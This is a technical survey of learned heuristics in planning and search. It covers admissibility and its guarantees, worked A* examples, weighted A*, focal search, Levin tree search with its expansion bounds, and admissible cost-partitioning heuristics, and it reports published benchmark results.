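# Learned heuristics for planning and search: guarantees, interpretability and data requirements

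## What a learned heuristic does inside a search

A heuristic is a function that estimates how far a situation is from a goal. A search algorithm uses these estimates to choose which situation to examine next. For decades, people wrote heuristics by hand or computed them from the rules of a problem. A learned heuristic instead comes from examples. A program fits a function to problems it has already solved, or a language model writes the function as code. Such a heuristic can guide a search very well, but accurate estimates on the examples don't guarantee accurate estimates in untested situations. The harm from a wrong estimate depends on the search algorithm that uses it.

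### States, tasks and expansions

A *state* is a complete description of a situation, such as the position of every tile in a sliding puzzle. Each action leads from one state to another and has a cost. The states and the actions that connect them make up the *state space*. One state is the start, and one or more are *goals*. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to a goal. Its *path cost* is the sum of the costs of its actions, and it is *optimal* if no other plan has a lower path cost.

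Planning researchers separate a *domain* from a *task*. As *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) defines them, the domain fixes the kinds of objects and actions (a lift, floors, passengers who board and leave), while the task supplies the particular objects, the start and the goal. The distinction matters for learning because people train on small tasks and want to solve large ones in the same domain. In the competition benchmark that *LeanPlan* uses, the hard test tasks have between 2.5 and 57 times as many objects as the largest training task in their domain.

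Most state spaces are far too big to write down. The Rubik's Cube, for example, has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ states. A search therefore begins with only the start state and a rule that generates the neighbours of any state. Applying this rule is still called *expanding* a state, the term used in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, 1968). The search puts the new states an expansion produces, called *successors*, on the *open list* of states waiting to be expanded, and moves the expanded state to a *closed list*. For each state it also stores g, the cost of the lowest-cost path to that state found so far, and a pointer to the previous state on that path. Once it reaches a goal, it can follow the pointers back to recover the plan. The usual measure of search effort is the number of expansions.

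What remains is to decide which state to take from the open list, and this is the only point at which the heuristic h has any influence. *A\** search, which Hart and colleagues introduced, takes the state with the lowest sum

f(s) = g(s) + h(s),

that is, the path cost so far plus the estimated rest. *Greedy best-first search* takes the state with the lowest h(s) and ignores g. So for greedy search only the order of the states matters, as Futuhi and Sturtevant (2025), in *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\**, point out. Doubling every value of h leaves a greedy search exactly as it was. It can change an A* search a good deal, because h now weighs more against g.

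A* stops when it *selects* a goal from the open list, which may be some time after it first generated that goal. If it finds a path with a lower g to a state it has already expanded, it *reopens* the state, meaning it puts the state back on the open list with that lower g.

### Admissible, consistent and safe

The ideal heuristic is the *true cost-to-go*, h*(s), which is the lowest cost of any path from s to a goal. If no path leads from s to a goal, s is a *dead end* and h*(s) is infinite. The planning domain Spanner has many dead ends. A worker walks down a one-way path to a gate with loose nuts, picking up spanners on the way, and each spanner can tighten only one nut. A worker who walks past too many spanners cannot go back for them, so some nuts will stay loose.

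A heuristic is *admissible* if it never overestimates, meaning h(s) ≤ h*(s) in every state. With an admissible heuristic, A* returns an optimal plan whenever a plan exists. Hart and colleagues proved this as follows. Suppose A* has reached a goal by a path of cost C, but an optimal plan has a lower cost C*. The optimal plan passes through an open state n to which the search has already found the cheapest path. The f-value of n is g(n) + h(n) ≤ g(n) + h*(n) = C* < C, so A* selects n before that goal.

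Nobody can check admissibility by looking at one state, because h*(s) depends on every path from s onwards. *Consistency* is easier to check, because it only requires that h(s) ≤ c + h(s′) for every action of cost c that leads from s to s′. If h is also zero at every goal, it is admissible, because the estimate must fall to zero along any plan and each action lowers it by at most that action's cost, so it can't start above the cost of the plan. Pereira and colleagues give the example of a lift with w passengers waiting and r aboard, where h is the number of boardings and exits still to come, 2w + r. Each boarding or exit lowers this number by one and a trip between floors does not change it, so h is consistent if every action has cost one. If a heuristic is admissible but not consistent, A* still finds an optimal plan but may have to reopen states.

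A weaker property is enough if the user only wants some plan. A heuristic is *safe* if it returns infinity only for dead ends. Search programs usually discard states with an infinite estimate, so one wrong infinity can cut off the only route to the goal. Every admissible heuristic is safe, but a safe one may overestimate by any finite amount. Working planners do not always use safe heuristics. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011) describes a planner with an unsafe heuristic that still discards states with an infinite estimate, because wrong infinities are rare in practice. It runs a reliable check only when every state on the open list looks like a dead end, and if the check contradicts the heuristic, it starts again with another one.

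### A graph with four states

A small example shows how a wrong estimate can do harm and when it is harmless. From the start S, one action leads to A at cost 1 and another leads to B at cost 2. From either A or B, an action of cost 2 leads to the goal G, so the true cost-to-go is 2 at both. The best plan goes through A and costs 3, while the plan through B costs 4.

Let h(B) = 1 and h(G) = 0, and let the estimate at A be too high, first by a lot and then by a little. The value at S doesn't matter, because S is the only open state at the start. The numbers in brackets are f-values.

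| Step | h(A) = 4 | h(A) = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expand S. Open: A (1 + 4 = 5), B (2 + 1 = 3) | Expand S. Open: A (1 + 2.5 = 3.5), B (2 + 1 = 3) |
| 2 | Expand B. Open: A (5), G (4 + 0 = 4) | Expand B. Open: A (3.5), G (4 + 0 = 4) |
| 3 | Select G. Return S–B–G, cost 4 | Expand A, which gives a cheaper path to G. Open: G (3 + 0 = 3) |
| 4 | | Select G. Return S–A–G, cost 3 |

In the left column, A* never expands A. In the right column, A* also expands B first and generates the goal by the higher-cost path, but it expands A before the goal. Both heuristics are inadmissible. The second still leads A* to the best plan because it overestimates by 0.5, while the next-best plan costs 1 more than the best. Futuhi and Sturtevant prove more generally that when A* reopens nodes, the cost of its plan exceeds the optimal cost by at most the heuristic's largest overestimate on an optimal path.

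Marom and Rosman (2020) note in *Utilising Uncertainty for Efficient Learning of Likely-Admissible Heuristics* that A* can return a suboptimal plan only if the heuristic overestimates on the optimal plan. If h(A) is the correct 2 and h(B) is 100, A* expands S, then A, and returns the plan of cost 3. The error of 98 at B doesn't affect the result because the best plan does not pass through B. Admissibility is therefore sufficient for an optimal plan but not necessary, and how often a learned heuristic overestimates across all states is only a rough guide to plan quality.

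Greedy best-first search returns the plan of cost 4 in both columns because B has the lower estimate in each. Even with the true values, h*(A) = h*(B) = 2, the two states tie and greedy search may still go through B, because it ignores the extra unit of cost to reach B.

### Abstractions and pattern databases

Long before researchers trained networks to estimate costs, they could reliably get admissible estimates by solving an easier version of the problem exactly. An *abstraction* merges states that differ only in details it leaves out. Every action in the real problem either has a counterpart in the abstraction or changes nothing there. Any real plan is therefore also a plan in the abstraction, at no greater cost, so the lowest-cost abstract plan never costs more than the lowest-cost real one.

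A *pattern database* (PDB) stores these abstract distances in a table. Culberson and Schaeffer (1998), in *Pattern Databases*, built them for the 15-puzzle, in which fifteen numbered tiles slide around a 4 × 4 grid with one empty cell. One of their tables tracks seven tiles along two edges of the grid, plus the empty cell, and treats the other eight tiles as indistinguishable. A search backwards from the goal records the fewest moves needed to bring the chosen tiles from each arrangement to their goal positions. The count includes moves of the other eight tiles, but their final order does not matter. During the real search, the program looks up the current arrangement in the table and uses the stored number as h. Compared with the older estimate, which adds up how many rows and columns each tile is from its place, pattern databases cut the total number of states searched on 100 standard positions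 by a factor of 1,038.

With two tables, the larger of the two values is still a lower bound. Their sum may not be, because both tables can count the same move. Dividing the cost of each action between the tables first (cost partitioning) makes the sum a lower bound too. The main drawback of these tables is the memory they need. For the Rubik's Cube, a table that tracks only the eight corner pieces has 8! × 3⁷ entries, about 88 million, which is manageable. *Solving the Rubik's Cube with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search* (Agostinelli, McAleer and colleagues, 2019) reports that an optimal solver with much stronger tables needs 182 gigabytes, while the paper's own neural network needs 0.06 gigabytes.

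### Heuristics, value functions and policies

A *value function*, a close relative of the heuristic in the learning literature, estimates future reward or the chance of success. Higher values are better, so reversing the sign gives a heuristic that greedy search can use directly. A* adds h to a path cost, so the two must be in the same units. If every step costs one unit of reward, the reversed value estimates the number of remaining steps and can be added to a path cost measured in steps. A probability of winning is unsuitable even with its sign reversed, because it isn't in units of path cost.

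A *policy* gives each available action in a state a probability. For each cube position, the network in *Solving the Rubik's Cube Without Human Knowledge* (2018) outputs both a value, which is a single number, and a policy, which consists of twelve probabilities, one for each possible move. A program can follow a policy without searching by always taking the most likely action. This works if the policy is right, but if it is wrong somewhere, the program may repeat the same states forever. *Graph Learning for Planning* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2024) treats this as the main difference between policies and heuristics. Following a policy does not guarantee reaching a goal, whereas greedy best-first search with a learned heuristic eventually turns to the states it neglected and finds a plan if there is one.

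In 2004 Ernandes and Gori trained a neural network as a heuristic for the 15-puzzle, and Samadi, Felner and Schaeffer took up the idea in 2008. The same method failed on the 24-puzzle, because nobody could solve enough hard positions to train on. In *Bootstrap Learning of Heuristic Functions* (2010), Jabbari Arfaee, Zilles and Holte got round this by starting with a weak heuristic, training on whatever it could solve, and repeating the process with the improved one. Game programs made learned values famous. AlphaZero combined a value function and a policy with Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible moves, and beat the best existing programs at chess, Go and shogi. In 2019 Agostinelli and colleagues presented DeepCubeA, which learned the cost-to-go of the Rubik's Cube from scrambled cubes and used it in a variant of A* that gives the path cost less weight. It solved every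 test cube, 60.3% of them by a shortest path and the rest by paths two or four moves longer. By October 2026 language models were writing heuristics as programs, and Pereira and colleagues had one also write proofs of admissibility for a proof checker to verify. Their planner solved 281 of 900 competition tasks optimally, against 221 for Scorpion, the strongest general-purpose optimal planner.

### Four things a user may want guaranteed

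"Does it work?" can mean at least four things here, and a heuristic may deliver one of them and not the next.

The user may want every returned plan to be **valid**, meaning that each action is possible when it is taken and the last one reaches a goal. A search guarantees this with any heuristic, because it applies only actions that the rules allow and tests for the goal without using the heuristic. A bad heuristic can still make the search much slower. Validity depends on the code that generates successors and the code that tests for goals, so those are the parts to check.

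We may also want the search to **find a plan if one exists**. In a finite state space, A* and greedy best-first search do so with any safe heuristic, given enough time and memory. Benchmarks limit both, so a search that would have succeeded with more time or memory counts as a failure.

The heuristic's estimates themselves matter when the plan must also be optimal or close to it. A* with an admissible heuristic always returns an optimal plan. DeepCubeA performed very well on the sample of Rubik's Cubes it was tested on, but Agostinelli and colleagues state explicitly that it is not guaranteed to find an optimal solution.

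Finally, the user wants the **search to be short**. Admissibility does not help much with that, since a heuristic that returns zero everywhere is admissible but gives no guidance. Tighter lower bounds generally mean fewer expansions, and Chen and colleagues point out that with a perfectly learned h* the search time grows only in proportion to the length of the plan. Even then, the number of expansions can depend on how ties are broken. *Expansion Counts under Standard A\* Tie-Breaking Strategies on the Final Plateau* (2026) gives a case in which h equals h* and two optimal plans have the same cost, but one has many more steps. One tie-breaking rule needs a single further expansion and another needs M, where M can be arbitrarily large.

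### The order of the work

For someone building or judging a learned heuristic, the choice of search algorithm comes first, because it determines which errors matter. If the plans must be optimal, the next choice is between a heuristic built so that it cannot overestimate and a network trained to underestimate, which then needs testing. The builder then decides which states to include in the training data, where to get their cost labels and how many examples are enough. The model has to be fast as well as accurate, since the search calls it at almost every step. If the training signal is a reward instead of a distance, the builder should check that collecting the reward leads to the goal. Once the heuristic is finished, it is worth testing whether a longer search improves decisions or only finds more of the heuristic's mistakes, and then examining what the heuristic has learned, as far as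 its form allows.

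## Choosing a search algorithm whose guarantee survives a wrong heuristic

A learned heuristic will be wrong in some states, and its builder cannot know in advance which ones. Any plan the search returns is still valid, but the algorithm determines whether the search finds a plan, whether that plan is near-optimal, and whether the search finishes within a known number of expansions. No algorithm below guarantees all three with an arbitrary learned heuristic.

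### Finding a plan if one exists

Greedy best-first search depends heavily on its heuristic, but in a finite state space it finds a plan whenever one exists. It expands each state at most once, so it must eventually stop, and it stops only when it selects a goal or its open list is empty. If a goal is reachable, the open list cannot become empty before the search selects one. The first unexpanded state on any path from the start to a goal is always on the list, because the search has already expanded the state before it. This argument does not depend on the values of h, so a network that outputs random numbers makes the search slower but cannot make it fail, given enough time and memory.

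Some programs lose the guarantee because they discard a state when a network rates it a dead end or when its estimate exceeds a cutoff. Suppose a task has a single plan that passes through 50 states, and the network wrongly rejects 1% of the states from which a goal is reachable. If the errors are independent, the search keeps the whole plan with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Errors in neighbouring states are usually correlated, so this figure is only a rough guide. It is safer to give a suspect state a large finite value, which keeps it at the back of the open list but uses more memory.

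Pruning also changes what a failed search means. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2023) describes a program that returns "no solution" when it has nothing left to expand. This answer is correct only if the program pruned safely or not at all.

Some methods search over *subgoals*, which are intermediate states generated by a network. Tuero, Buro and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search* that several of these methods may fail to find a plan even when one exists, because the network may never generate the states the plan needs. A later method, HIPS-ε, fixed this by letting the search use single actions as well as subgoals. A program that commits to an action after a fixed number of search steps can also miss a plan, because it cannot reverse that choice.

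### Weighted A* and the largest overestimate

If a search reopens states, then until it selects a goal, its open list contains a state v on an optimal path for which g(v) is already as low as possible. This holds for any order of expansion, and the guarantees on plan cost depend on it. To see why it holds, let v be the first state on the path that the search has not yet expanded with its lowest path cost. If v is the start, it is open. Otherwise the search has expanded the state before v with that state's lowest path cost, which gave v its own lowest path cost. If v was on the closed list with a higher path cost, the search reopened it. Since v is on an optimal path, g(v) + h*(v) = C*, the optimal cost.

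*Weighted A\** selects the open state with the lowest

g(s) + w · h(s), where w ≥ 1.

A larger w makes the search greedier. Suppose h is admissible and the search selects a goal that it reached at cost C. Let v be an unexpanded node on an optimal path that the search has reached at the lowest possible cost. The search always selects the node with the lowest g + w · h, so C ≤ g(v) + w · h(v) ≤ w · (g(v) + h*(v)) = w · C*. With w = 1.5, the plan costs at most 50% more than the best one.

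*Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees* (Orseau and Lelis, 2021) compared A* and weighted A* on Sokoban, a puzzle in which an avatar pushes boxes onto marked squares. Each search trained its own network on the tasks it solved. A* solved 995 of 1,000 test levels, averaging 8,697 expansions and 32.7 steps per plan. Weighted A* with w = 1.5 solved all 1,000, averaging 3,729 expansions and 34.5 steps per plan. Its plans were not guaranteed to be within 1.5 times the optimal length, because nothing made the trained network admissible.

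For a heuristic that overestimates, the same fact gives the bound of Futuhi and Sturtevant. It requires that h is zero at goals and finite wherever a goal is reachable. When A* selects a goal at cost C,

C ≤ g(v) + h(v) = C* + h(v) − h*(v).

The excess cost C − C* is therefore at most the overestimate at v. Since v is not known in advance, the guarantee uses the largest overestimate on the optimal path. The bound also covers weighted A*, with w · h in place of h. If h is admissible, w · h overestimates by at most (w − 1) · h*(v), which is at most (w − 1) · C*, so C is again at most w · C*.

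On the four-state graph with h(A) = 4, the heuristic overestimates by 2 at A. The actual excess is 1, below the bound of 2, because the next-best plan costs only 1 more than the best.

Valenzano, Sturtevant and Schaeffer proved an older bound in 2014 for A* without reopening. It uses the *inconsistency* of a step from p to c, which is the amount by which h(p) exceeds the step cost plus h(c), or zero if it does not. The excess cost is at most the sum of the inconsistencies on an optimal path, leaving out the first step. On the small graph this also gives 2. The older bound can be looser when the error repeatedly rises and falls along the path. Suppose an optimal plan has ten steps that cost 1 each, and the estimate alternates between correct and 2 too high, starting with correct. On five of the steps h falls by 3 where the cost is 1, so the inconsistencies add up to 10, while the largest overestimate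 is 2. The older bound therefore guarantees a plan of cost at most 20, and the newer one guarantees at most 12.

Reopening accounts for the difference. Without it, A* may close a state on the optimal path while its path cost is still higher than necessary, and such errors can accumulate. Reopening gives a tighter bound, but an inconsistent heuristic can then make A* expand the same state many times. A user cannot calculate the bound from a finished search because it depends on the true costs-to-go along an optimal path. The bound becomes useful when other evidence limits the overestimate, such as an exhaustive check of a smaller abstraction.

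### Focal search

A user who has an admissible heuristic as well as a learned one can use the first to control the cost and the second to guide the search. *Exploiting Learned Policies in Focal Search* (2021) does this with *focal search*, an algorithm that Pearl and Kim introduced in 1982. It repeats four steps:

1. Calculate f = g + h for the open states with the admissible heuristic, and let f_min be the lowest value.
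2. Mark every open state with f ≤ w · f_min as eligible.
3. Select the eligible state with the best learned score. If it is a goal, return the plan.
4. Otherwise expand it, add its successors to the open list and start again.

The state v from the previous proof is always open, and its f-value is at most C*, so f_min ≤ C*. An eligible goal has cost at most w · f_min and therefore at most w · C*. This argument does not use the learned score, so the factor w holds whether the score is a distance, a probability or a ranking without units, and even if the score is useless.

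A weak admissible heuristic can still make focal search slow. With w = 1.5, the search cannot return a plan of cost 60 until f_min reaches 40. If the admissible estimate at the start is 25, the search must first expand every open state with an f-value below 40, however well the learned score identifies the route to the goal. This is consistent with a main finding of *Exploiting Learned Policies in Focal Search*, that the benefit of a learned policy depends on the accuracy of the admissible heuristic used with it.

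The learned score can make this delay worse, because a search that follows it may keep expanding states that leave f_min unchanged. *Probabilistic Focal Search* (2026) follows the learned score with probability p and otherwise expands the open state with the lowest f-value. That state is always eligible, so the suboptimality bound still holds, and expanding it tends to raise f_min and make more states eligible. The gain was smaller in problems such as pancake sorting, where f_min already rose quickly under ordinary focal search. Logging f_min during a run is therefore useful. If it stays flat for thousands of expansions, a better admissible heuristic or some forced expansions of the lowest-f state may help more than further training.

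### Levin tree search

None of these cost guarantees limits the number of expansions. A policy makes such a limit possible, because the probabilities of the alternatives at each step add up to one. Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018), in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, introduced *Levin tree search* for this purpose. It searches a tree whose nodes are sequences of actions, so two routes to the same state are two nodes. The *path probability* π(n) is the product of the policy's probabilities along the route to n, and d(n) is the number of actions on it. The search always expands the node with the lowest

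d(n) / π(n).

Ordering nodes by probability alone would not work in an infinite tree. Suppose the start has two successors, each with probability ½. The first leads into an endless corridor with one action per step, so every node in it has probability ½. The path beyond the second splits again, giving each node at depth 2 probability ¼. A search that always expands the most probable node stays in the corridor forever. If the search instead divides depth by probability and expands the lowest value first, a corridor node at depth k has value 2k and a depth-2 node on the other side has value 8, so the search turns to the other side after a few steps.

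The limit on expansions takes four steps to derive. Let c = d/π for a solution node.

1. From a node to its successor the depth rises and the probability cannot, so the cost always rises. Before the search reaches the solution, it expands only nodes with cost at most c.
2. These nodes form a tree. Each leaf accounts for at most d(leaf) nodes on the way to it, not counting the start.
3. Since d(leaf)/π(leaf) ≤ c, each leaf accounts for at most c · π(leaf) nodes.
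4. The leaves are alternatives to one another, so their probabilities add up to at most one. The whole tree has at most 1 + c nodes.

If a solution has ten actions and the policy gives each correct action a probability of 0.8, the path probability is 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, and d/π is about 93. This puts the start at depth 0, as in the 2023 paper by Orseau and colleagues. The 2018 version uses d + 1 in place of d, which gives 102.

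The formula d/π counts some nodes more than once, because leaves whose routes overlap each count the shared nodes. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024) replaces d/π with the sum of 1/π over every node on the route, including the start. A search that orders nodes by this sum expands no more nodes than the sum's value at the solution.

| Probability of the correct action | Path probability | d/π | Tighter limit |
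|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 at all ten steps | 0.107 | 93 | 43 |
| 0.8 at nine steps, 0.001 at one | 0.000134 | about 74,500 | about 7,500 to 33,300 |
| 0.25 at all ten steps (uniform over four actions) | 0.00000095 | about 10.5 million | about 1.4 million |

One confident mistake multiplies d/π by 800. The tighter limit is about 33,300 if the mistake is at the first step and about 7,500 if it is at the last, because an early mistake affects every later node on the route. In the uniform case, the tighter limit equals the number of nodes in a four-way tree of depth ten, so the search is no better than breadth-first search.

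If the policy gives any correct step a probability of zero, the limit on expansions is infinite. One remedy is to mix the policy with a small amount of uniform choice. Giving 1% of the weight to a uniform choice over four actions changes a probability of 0.8 to 0.7945 and a zero to 0.0025. The limit for a solution with one step at zero then falls from infinity to about 31,700 expansions, while the limit for the good policy rises only from 93 to 100. This small increase makes mixing a sensible precaution for any network trained on a narrow set of tasks.

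Orseau and Lelis show that no search that uses only the policy can do much better in the worst case. In their example, many separate corridors lead away from the start, each with its own probability. They stop the search after some number of steps, whatever order it uses, and place the solution just beyond the explored part of the corridor where path length d divided by probability π is lowest. By then the search has expanded almost d/π nodes. A search with other information, such as a good heuristic, can do much better on ordinary tasks.

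The limit applies only to the number of expansions, not to the quality of the plan or the time the network needs for each node. A user cannot calculate it before finding a solution, because it depends on that solution's probability. On tasks with known solutions, however, d/π is easy to compute and shows which steps make the search long.

When a task has many solutions, Levin tree search's limit on expansions can be far too pessimistic, because it depends only on the solution that gives the lowest limit. LubyTS, a method from Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues, instead samples repeated runs of varying length from the policy. Its expected number of expansions depends on the total probability of all solutions within a given depth. Suppose 1,000 solutions lie at depth 10, each with probability 0.0001. Levin tree search has a limit of 100,000 expansions, while the formula for LubyTS gives about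 1,300. If the only solution is deep, Levin tree search has the advantage, because LubyTS's random runs keep repeating the same early steps.

### Adding a heuristic to the policy

A policy compares actions within one state, and a heuristic compares states in different parts of the tree. *Policy-guided heuristic search*, the main subject of Orseau and Lelis, uses both. It multiplies the Levin cost by a factor η(n) ≥ 1, which should be large where much work remains. In the simplest version, the search expands the node with the lowest

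(g(n) + h(n)) / π(n).

If h is admissible, the limit on expansions is the earlier one multiplied by an average of 1/η over the leaves of the search tree. This average is at most one, so the heuristic cannot raise the limit. If h overestimates, a second factor can raise the limit, and it grows with the overestimates on the way to the solution. A wrong heuristic can therefore make this search slower than it would be with the policy alone.

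The simple version adds the remaining steps to the depth but ignores how they reduce the path probability. A second version, PHS*, extrapolates the probability as well and uses (g + h)/π^(1 + h/g). Suppose a node lies five steps into a ten-step solution, the policy is uniform over four actions, and h is the correct 5. The exponent is 2, so PHS* squares 0.25⁵ to get 0.25¹⁰, the probability of the complete solution. The extrapolation is inaccurate when the remaining steps are much easier or harder than those already taken. PHS* also loses the guarantee for admissible heuristics.

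Orseau and Lelis tested seven algorithms on Sokoban, the 24-puzzle, and a path-drawing puzzle from the video game The Witness. Each algorithm had seven days to train from scratch on the tasks it could solve, and two days for the test. PUCT is the form of Monte Carlo tree search that AlphaZero uses.

| Tasks solved out of 1,000 | Guided by | Sokoban | The Witness | 24-puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
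| Greedy best-first search | heuristic | 914 | 290 | 0 |
| A* | heuristic | 995 | 878 | 3 |
| Weighted A*, w = 1.5 | heuristic | 1,000 | 999 | 1,000 |
| PUCT | both | 229 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Levin tree search | policy | 1,000 | 1,000 | 9 |
| Simple policy-guided version | both | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4 |
| PHS* | both | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Greedy best-first search is complete, but it solved none of the 24-puzzles because completeness sets no limit on search time. PHS* was the only algorithm to solve every task. Weighted A* failed on one, but its plans for the 24-puzzle were much shorter, averaging 130 moves against 224 for PHS*. On The Witness, where a useful heuristic was hard to learn, weighted A* needed about 18,300 expansions per solved task, while the simple policy-guided version needed about 400. These figures depend on both the search and its training, since an algorithm that solves few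 tasks at first has little to learn from.

Levin tree search solved only nine 24-puzzles more because of a poor policy than because of a limit of the algorithm. In 2023 Orseau and colleagues replaced the neural network with a simpler model that combines many small tables of action probabilities. With this policy, the same search solved every test 24-puzzle in a fraction of a second and random Rubik's Cubes within a few hundred expansions.

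### Restarting the search at promising nodes

Levin tree search takes a lot of effort to find a long solution, even one made up of easy stretches, because the probabilities of all its steps multiply. *Rerooting*, from the 2024 paper by Orseau and colleagues, avoids some of that effort. The algorithm behaves as if a new Levin search began at every node it visits. A function called the *rerooter* gives each node a weight, and each search's share of the effort is proportional to the weight of its starting node.

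In the earlier ten-step example with a uniform choice among four actions, suppose the search can recognise a correct halfway point when it reaches it. Only the start and this node get weight, 1 each, so the search from each receives half the effort. Each half of the solution has five steps and a limit of 1,365 expansions on its own. The guarantee is the limit for the hardest stretch divided by the share of effort that stretch receives, which gives 2,730 expansions here, compared with 1.4 million for a single search. If the search also meets nine misleading nodes that look like halfway points, each search gets one eleventh of the effort and the limit rises to 15,015, still far below 1.4 million.

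With enough misleading nodes the saving disappears, and if their number is unlimited and all have equal weight, the search may never reach the solution. Dividing each new weight by the total weight given out so far fixes this. The limit then exceeds that of an ordinary Levin search by at most a logarithmic factor, however the rerooter assigns weights. This version is the safer choice for an untested learned rerooter.

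Tuero and colleagues built the first rerooters from learned signals. One rerooter gives each node the weight exp(−α · h(n)/h(start)), so nodes with low estimates get more effort but no node's share falls to zero. Another groups connected states into clusters and favours nodes in small clusters. A hybrid adds the two weights, and its guarantee is within a constant factor of the better signal's guarantee on each stretch, provided neither weight dominates the total.

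In a crafting game where wrong recipes use up the materials, the hybrid needed about 1,350 expansions per test task, weighted A* about 1,890 and plain Levin tree search about 306,000. In a grid version of the travelling salesman problem, the hybrid needed 56 and weighted A* about 180,000. Some of these gaps arose because methods that did not finish training within the time limit did much worse in the test. On Sokoban, every method solved all the tasks, and weighted A* needed the fewest expansions, about 1,200 compared with 1,740 for the hybrid. The heuristic-only rerooter was less stable during training in the three domains with dead ends, where a low estimate can draw the search into a part of the tree with no solution.

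### Levin search on language-model reasoning

A language model assigns a probability to every piece of text it generates, so it can serve as a policy without further training. In *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, Pendurkar and Sharon (2026) apply Levin tree search to trees in which each node is a partial chain of reasoning and each branch adds a step. At every expansion, the model generates up to three next steps. The search divides the number of steps in each chain so far by the chain's probability and continues from the chain with the lowest result.

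The proof still holds, but only for the tree that the model sampled. The search reaches the end of *some* chain within the smallest d/π among the finished chains in that tree. A chain is finished when the model has given an answer, which may be wrong, or reached the maximum depth. If the sample doesn't contain the correct chain, no search order can find it. A step may also describe an impossible move, because the model writes the successors, whereas in planning the rules of the domain generate them.

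Pendurkar and Sharon compared Levin tree search with depth-first search on four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Depth-first search follows the better-looking branch to the end before trying another, so a first-step preference of 0.51 to 0.49 can decide the answer. With Llama 3.1 8B, Levin tree search answered 70.4% of logic questions correctly and depth-first search answered 49.0%. On two-step block-stacking tasks the figures were 33.3% and 20.0%, and on sorting five numbers both scored 47%. Levin tree search was at least as accurate as depth-first search for every model and task, but three of the four models solved none of the longest block-stacking tasks with either search.

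The probabilities depend on the *temperature*, a setting that sharpens them when low and flattens them when high. At a temperature of 0.01 for the search costs, Levin search behaved much like depth-first search. In theory, the search should need more expansions at higher temperatures if the model already favours the right steps.

### Why guarantees for Monte Carlo tree search say little here

Monte Carlo tree search has a different kind of guarantee. On each iteration it descends from the start, choosing at every node the successor with the highest sum of average reward so far and a bonus for rarely tried options. Its standard form, UCT, has a bound on *regret*, the total reward lost compared with taking the best path every time. Regret eventually grows only in proportion to log n, where n is the number of iterations. However, *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007)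 shows that before this logarithmic phase begins, regret can grow with the depth of the tree faster than any fixed number of nested exponentials.

Their example is a chain of D decisions to continue or stop. With D = 20, stopping at once gives a reward of 0.95, each further step before stopping lowers the reward by 0.05, and continuing to the end gives 1. Because the reward falls with every step before the end, the search rarely goes far enough to find the best one. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) extends the proof to AlphaZero's selection rule, with equal prior probabilities for the two actions. For D = 20 and an exploration constant of 2 in the paper's notation, its formula gives at least 2²⁵⁶ iterations before the search reaches the end of the chain. (The paper prints 2²⁰⁴⁸ because it uses natural logarithms where the formula has base two.)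 Breadth-first search would need about two million expansions even if every node had two successors. The chain was designed to mislead the search, and the result does not apply to a program that never revisits finished branches.

UCT loses even its eventual guarantee when it uses a learned value function. The proof relies on averages of real rewards, which approach the true value as the search collects more of them. AlphaZero and its successors use a network's estimate instead. If the network overrates a position, evaluating it again returns the same wrong number, so extra visits to that position cannot correct the error. Orseau and Lelis add that regret is rarely informative in single-agent puzzles, because the reward is usually zero until the search finds a solution.

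The regret bounds therefore do not explain the strength of these programs in chess and Go, which is an experimental result and does not necessarily carry over to planning. PUCT solved all 1,000 tasks from The Witness but only 229 of the Sokoban levels. DeepCubeA's developers had used Monte Carlo tree search for the Rubik's Cube but replaced it with weighted A* because the tree search was slow and often returned solutions many moves longer than necessary.

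## Building a learned heuristic that cannot overestimate

A* needs an admissible heuristic to guarantee an optimal plan, but a network that outputs distances directly may overestimate in states unlike its training data. Three designs from 2026 avoid this by using learning only to make a choice within a procedure that returns a lower bound on the true cost-to-go whatever is chosen. A bad choice lowers the bound, perhaps to zero, but cannot push it above the true cost.

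*Online Speedup Learning for Optimal Planning* (Domshlak, Karpas and Markovitch, 2014) describes an older, simpler version of this idea, in which a classifier trained during the search picks which of several admissible heuristics to compute in each state. A wrong pick wastes time or gives a weaker bound, but the plan is still optimal. The paper also explains why a stronger bound may not be worth the time it takes to compute. Suppose A* expands 1,000 states with a heuristic that takes 10 milliseconds per state, and only 100 states with a stronger one that takes 1,000 milliseconds. The search with the stronger heuristic takes 100 seconds instead of 10. Most of the results below involve much the same trade-off.

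### Learning how to split the cost of actions

*Cost partitioning* makes it safe to add up the estimates of several abstractions. Each abstraction i gets its own cost cᵢ(a) ≥ 0 for every action a, and these shares must satisfy

c₁(a) + c₂(a) + … + cₖ(a) ≤ c(a).

The heuristic is the sum of the goal distances in the abstractions, each measured with that abstraction's own action costs. An optimal plan for the real task is also a plan in every abstraction, so each abstract distance is at most the plan's cost in that abstraction. An action's costs across all the abstractions add up to at most its real cost. The sum of the distances is therefore at most the plan's real cost, which makes the heuristic admissible.

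Suppose the best plan is a single action of cost 4, and reaching the goal requires that action in each of two abstractions. If the action keeps its full cost in both, each distance is 4 and their sum is 8, twice the true cost. If it costs 3 in one abstraction and 1 in the other, the sum is 4, the true cost. Any other split of the 4 gives the same sum. The split changes the estimate when the action is required in only one abstraction. Assigning 4, 3 or 0 to that abstraction gives an estimate of 4, 3 or 0, and all three are admissible.

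The best split changes from state to state, because an abstraction stops needing an action once its part of the goal is complete. A linear program can find the split with the highest sum, known as *optimal cost partitioning*, but solving one in every state is very slow. Barral, Cappart and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Admissible Heuristics via Cost Partitioning*, train a network to predict the split instead. In each state, their program works in four steps:

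1. For each abstraction, build a graph of the state that keeps only the abstraction's variables, plus a node for every action.
2. Count the local patterns around each action node (WL features), which gives a list of numbers for every pair of an action and an abstraction.
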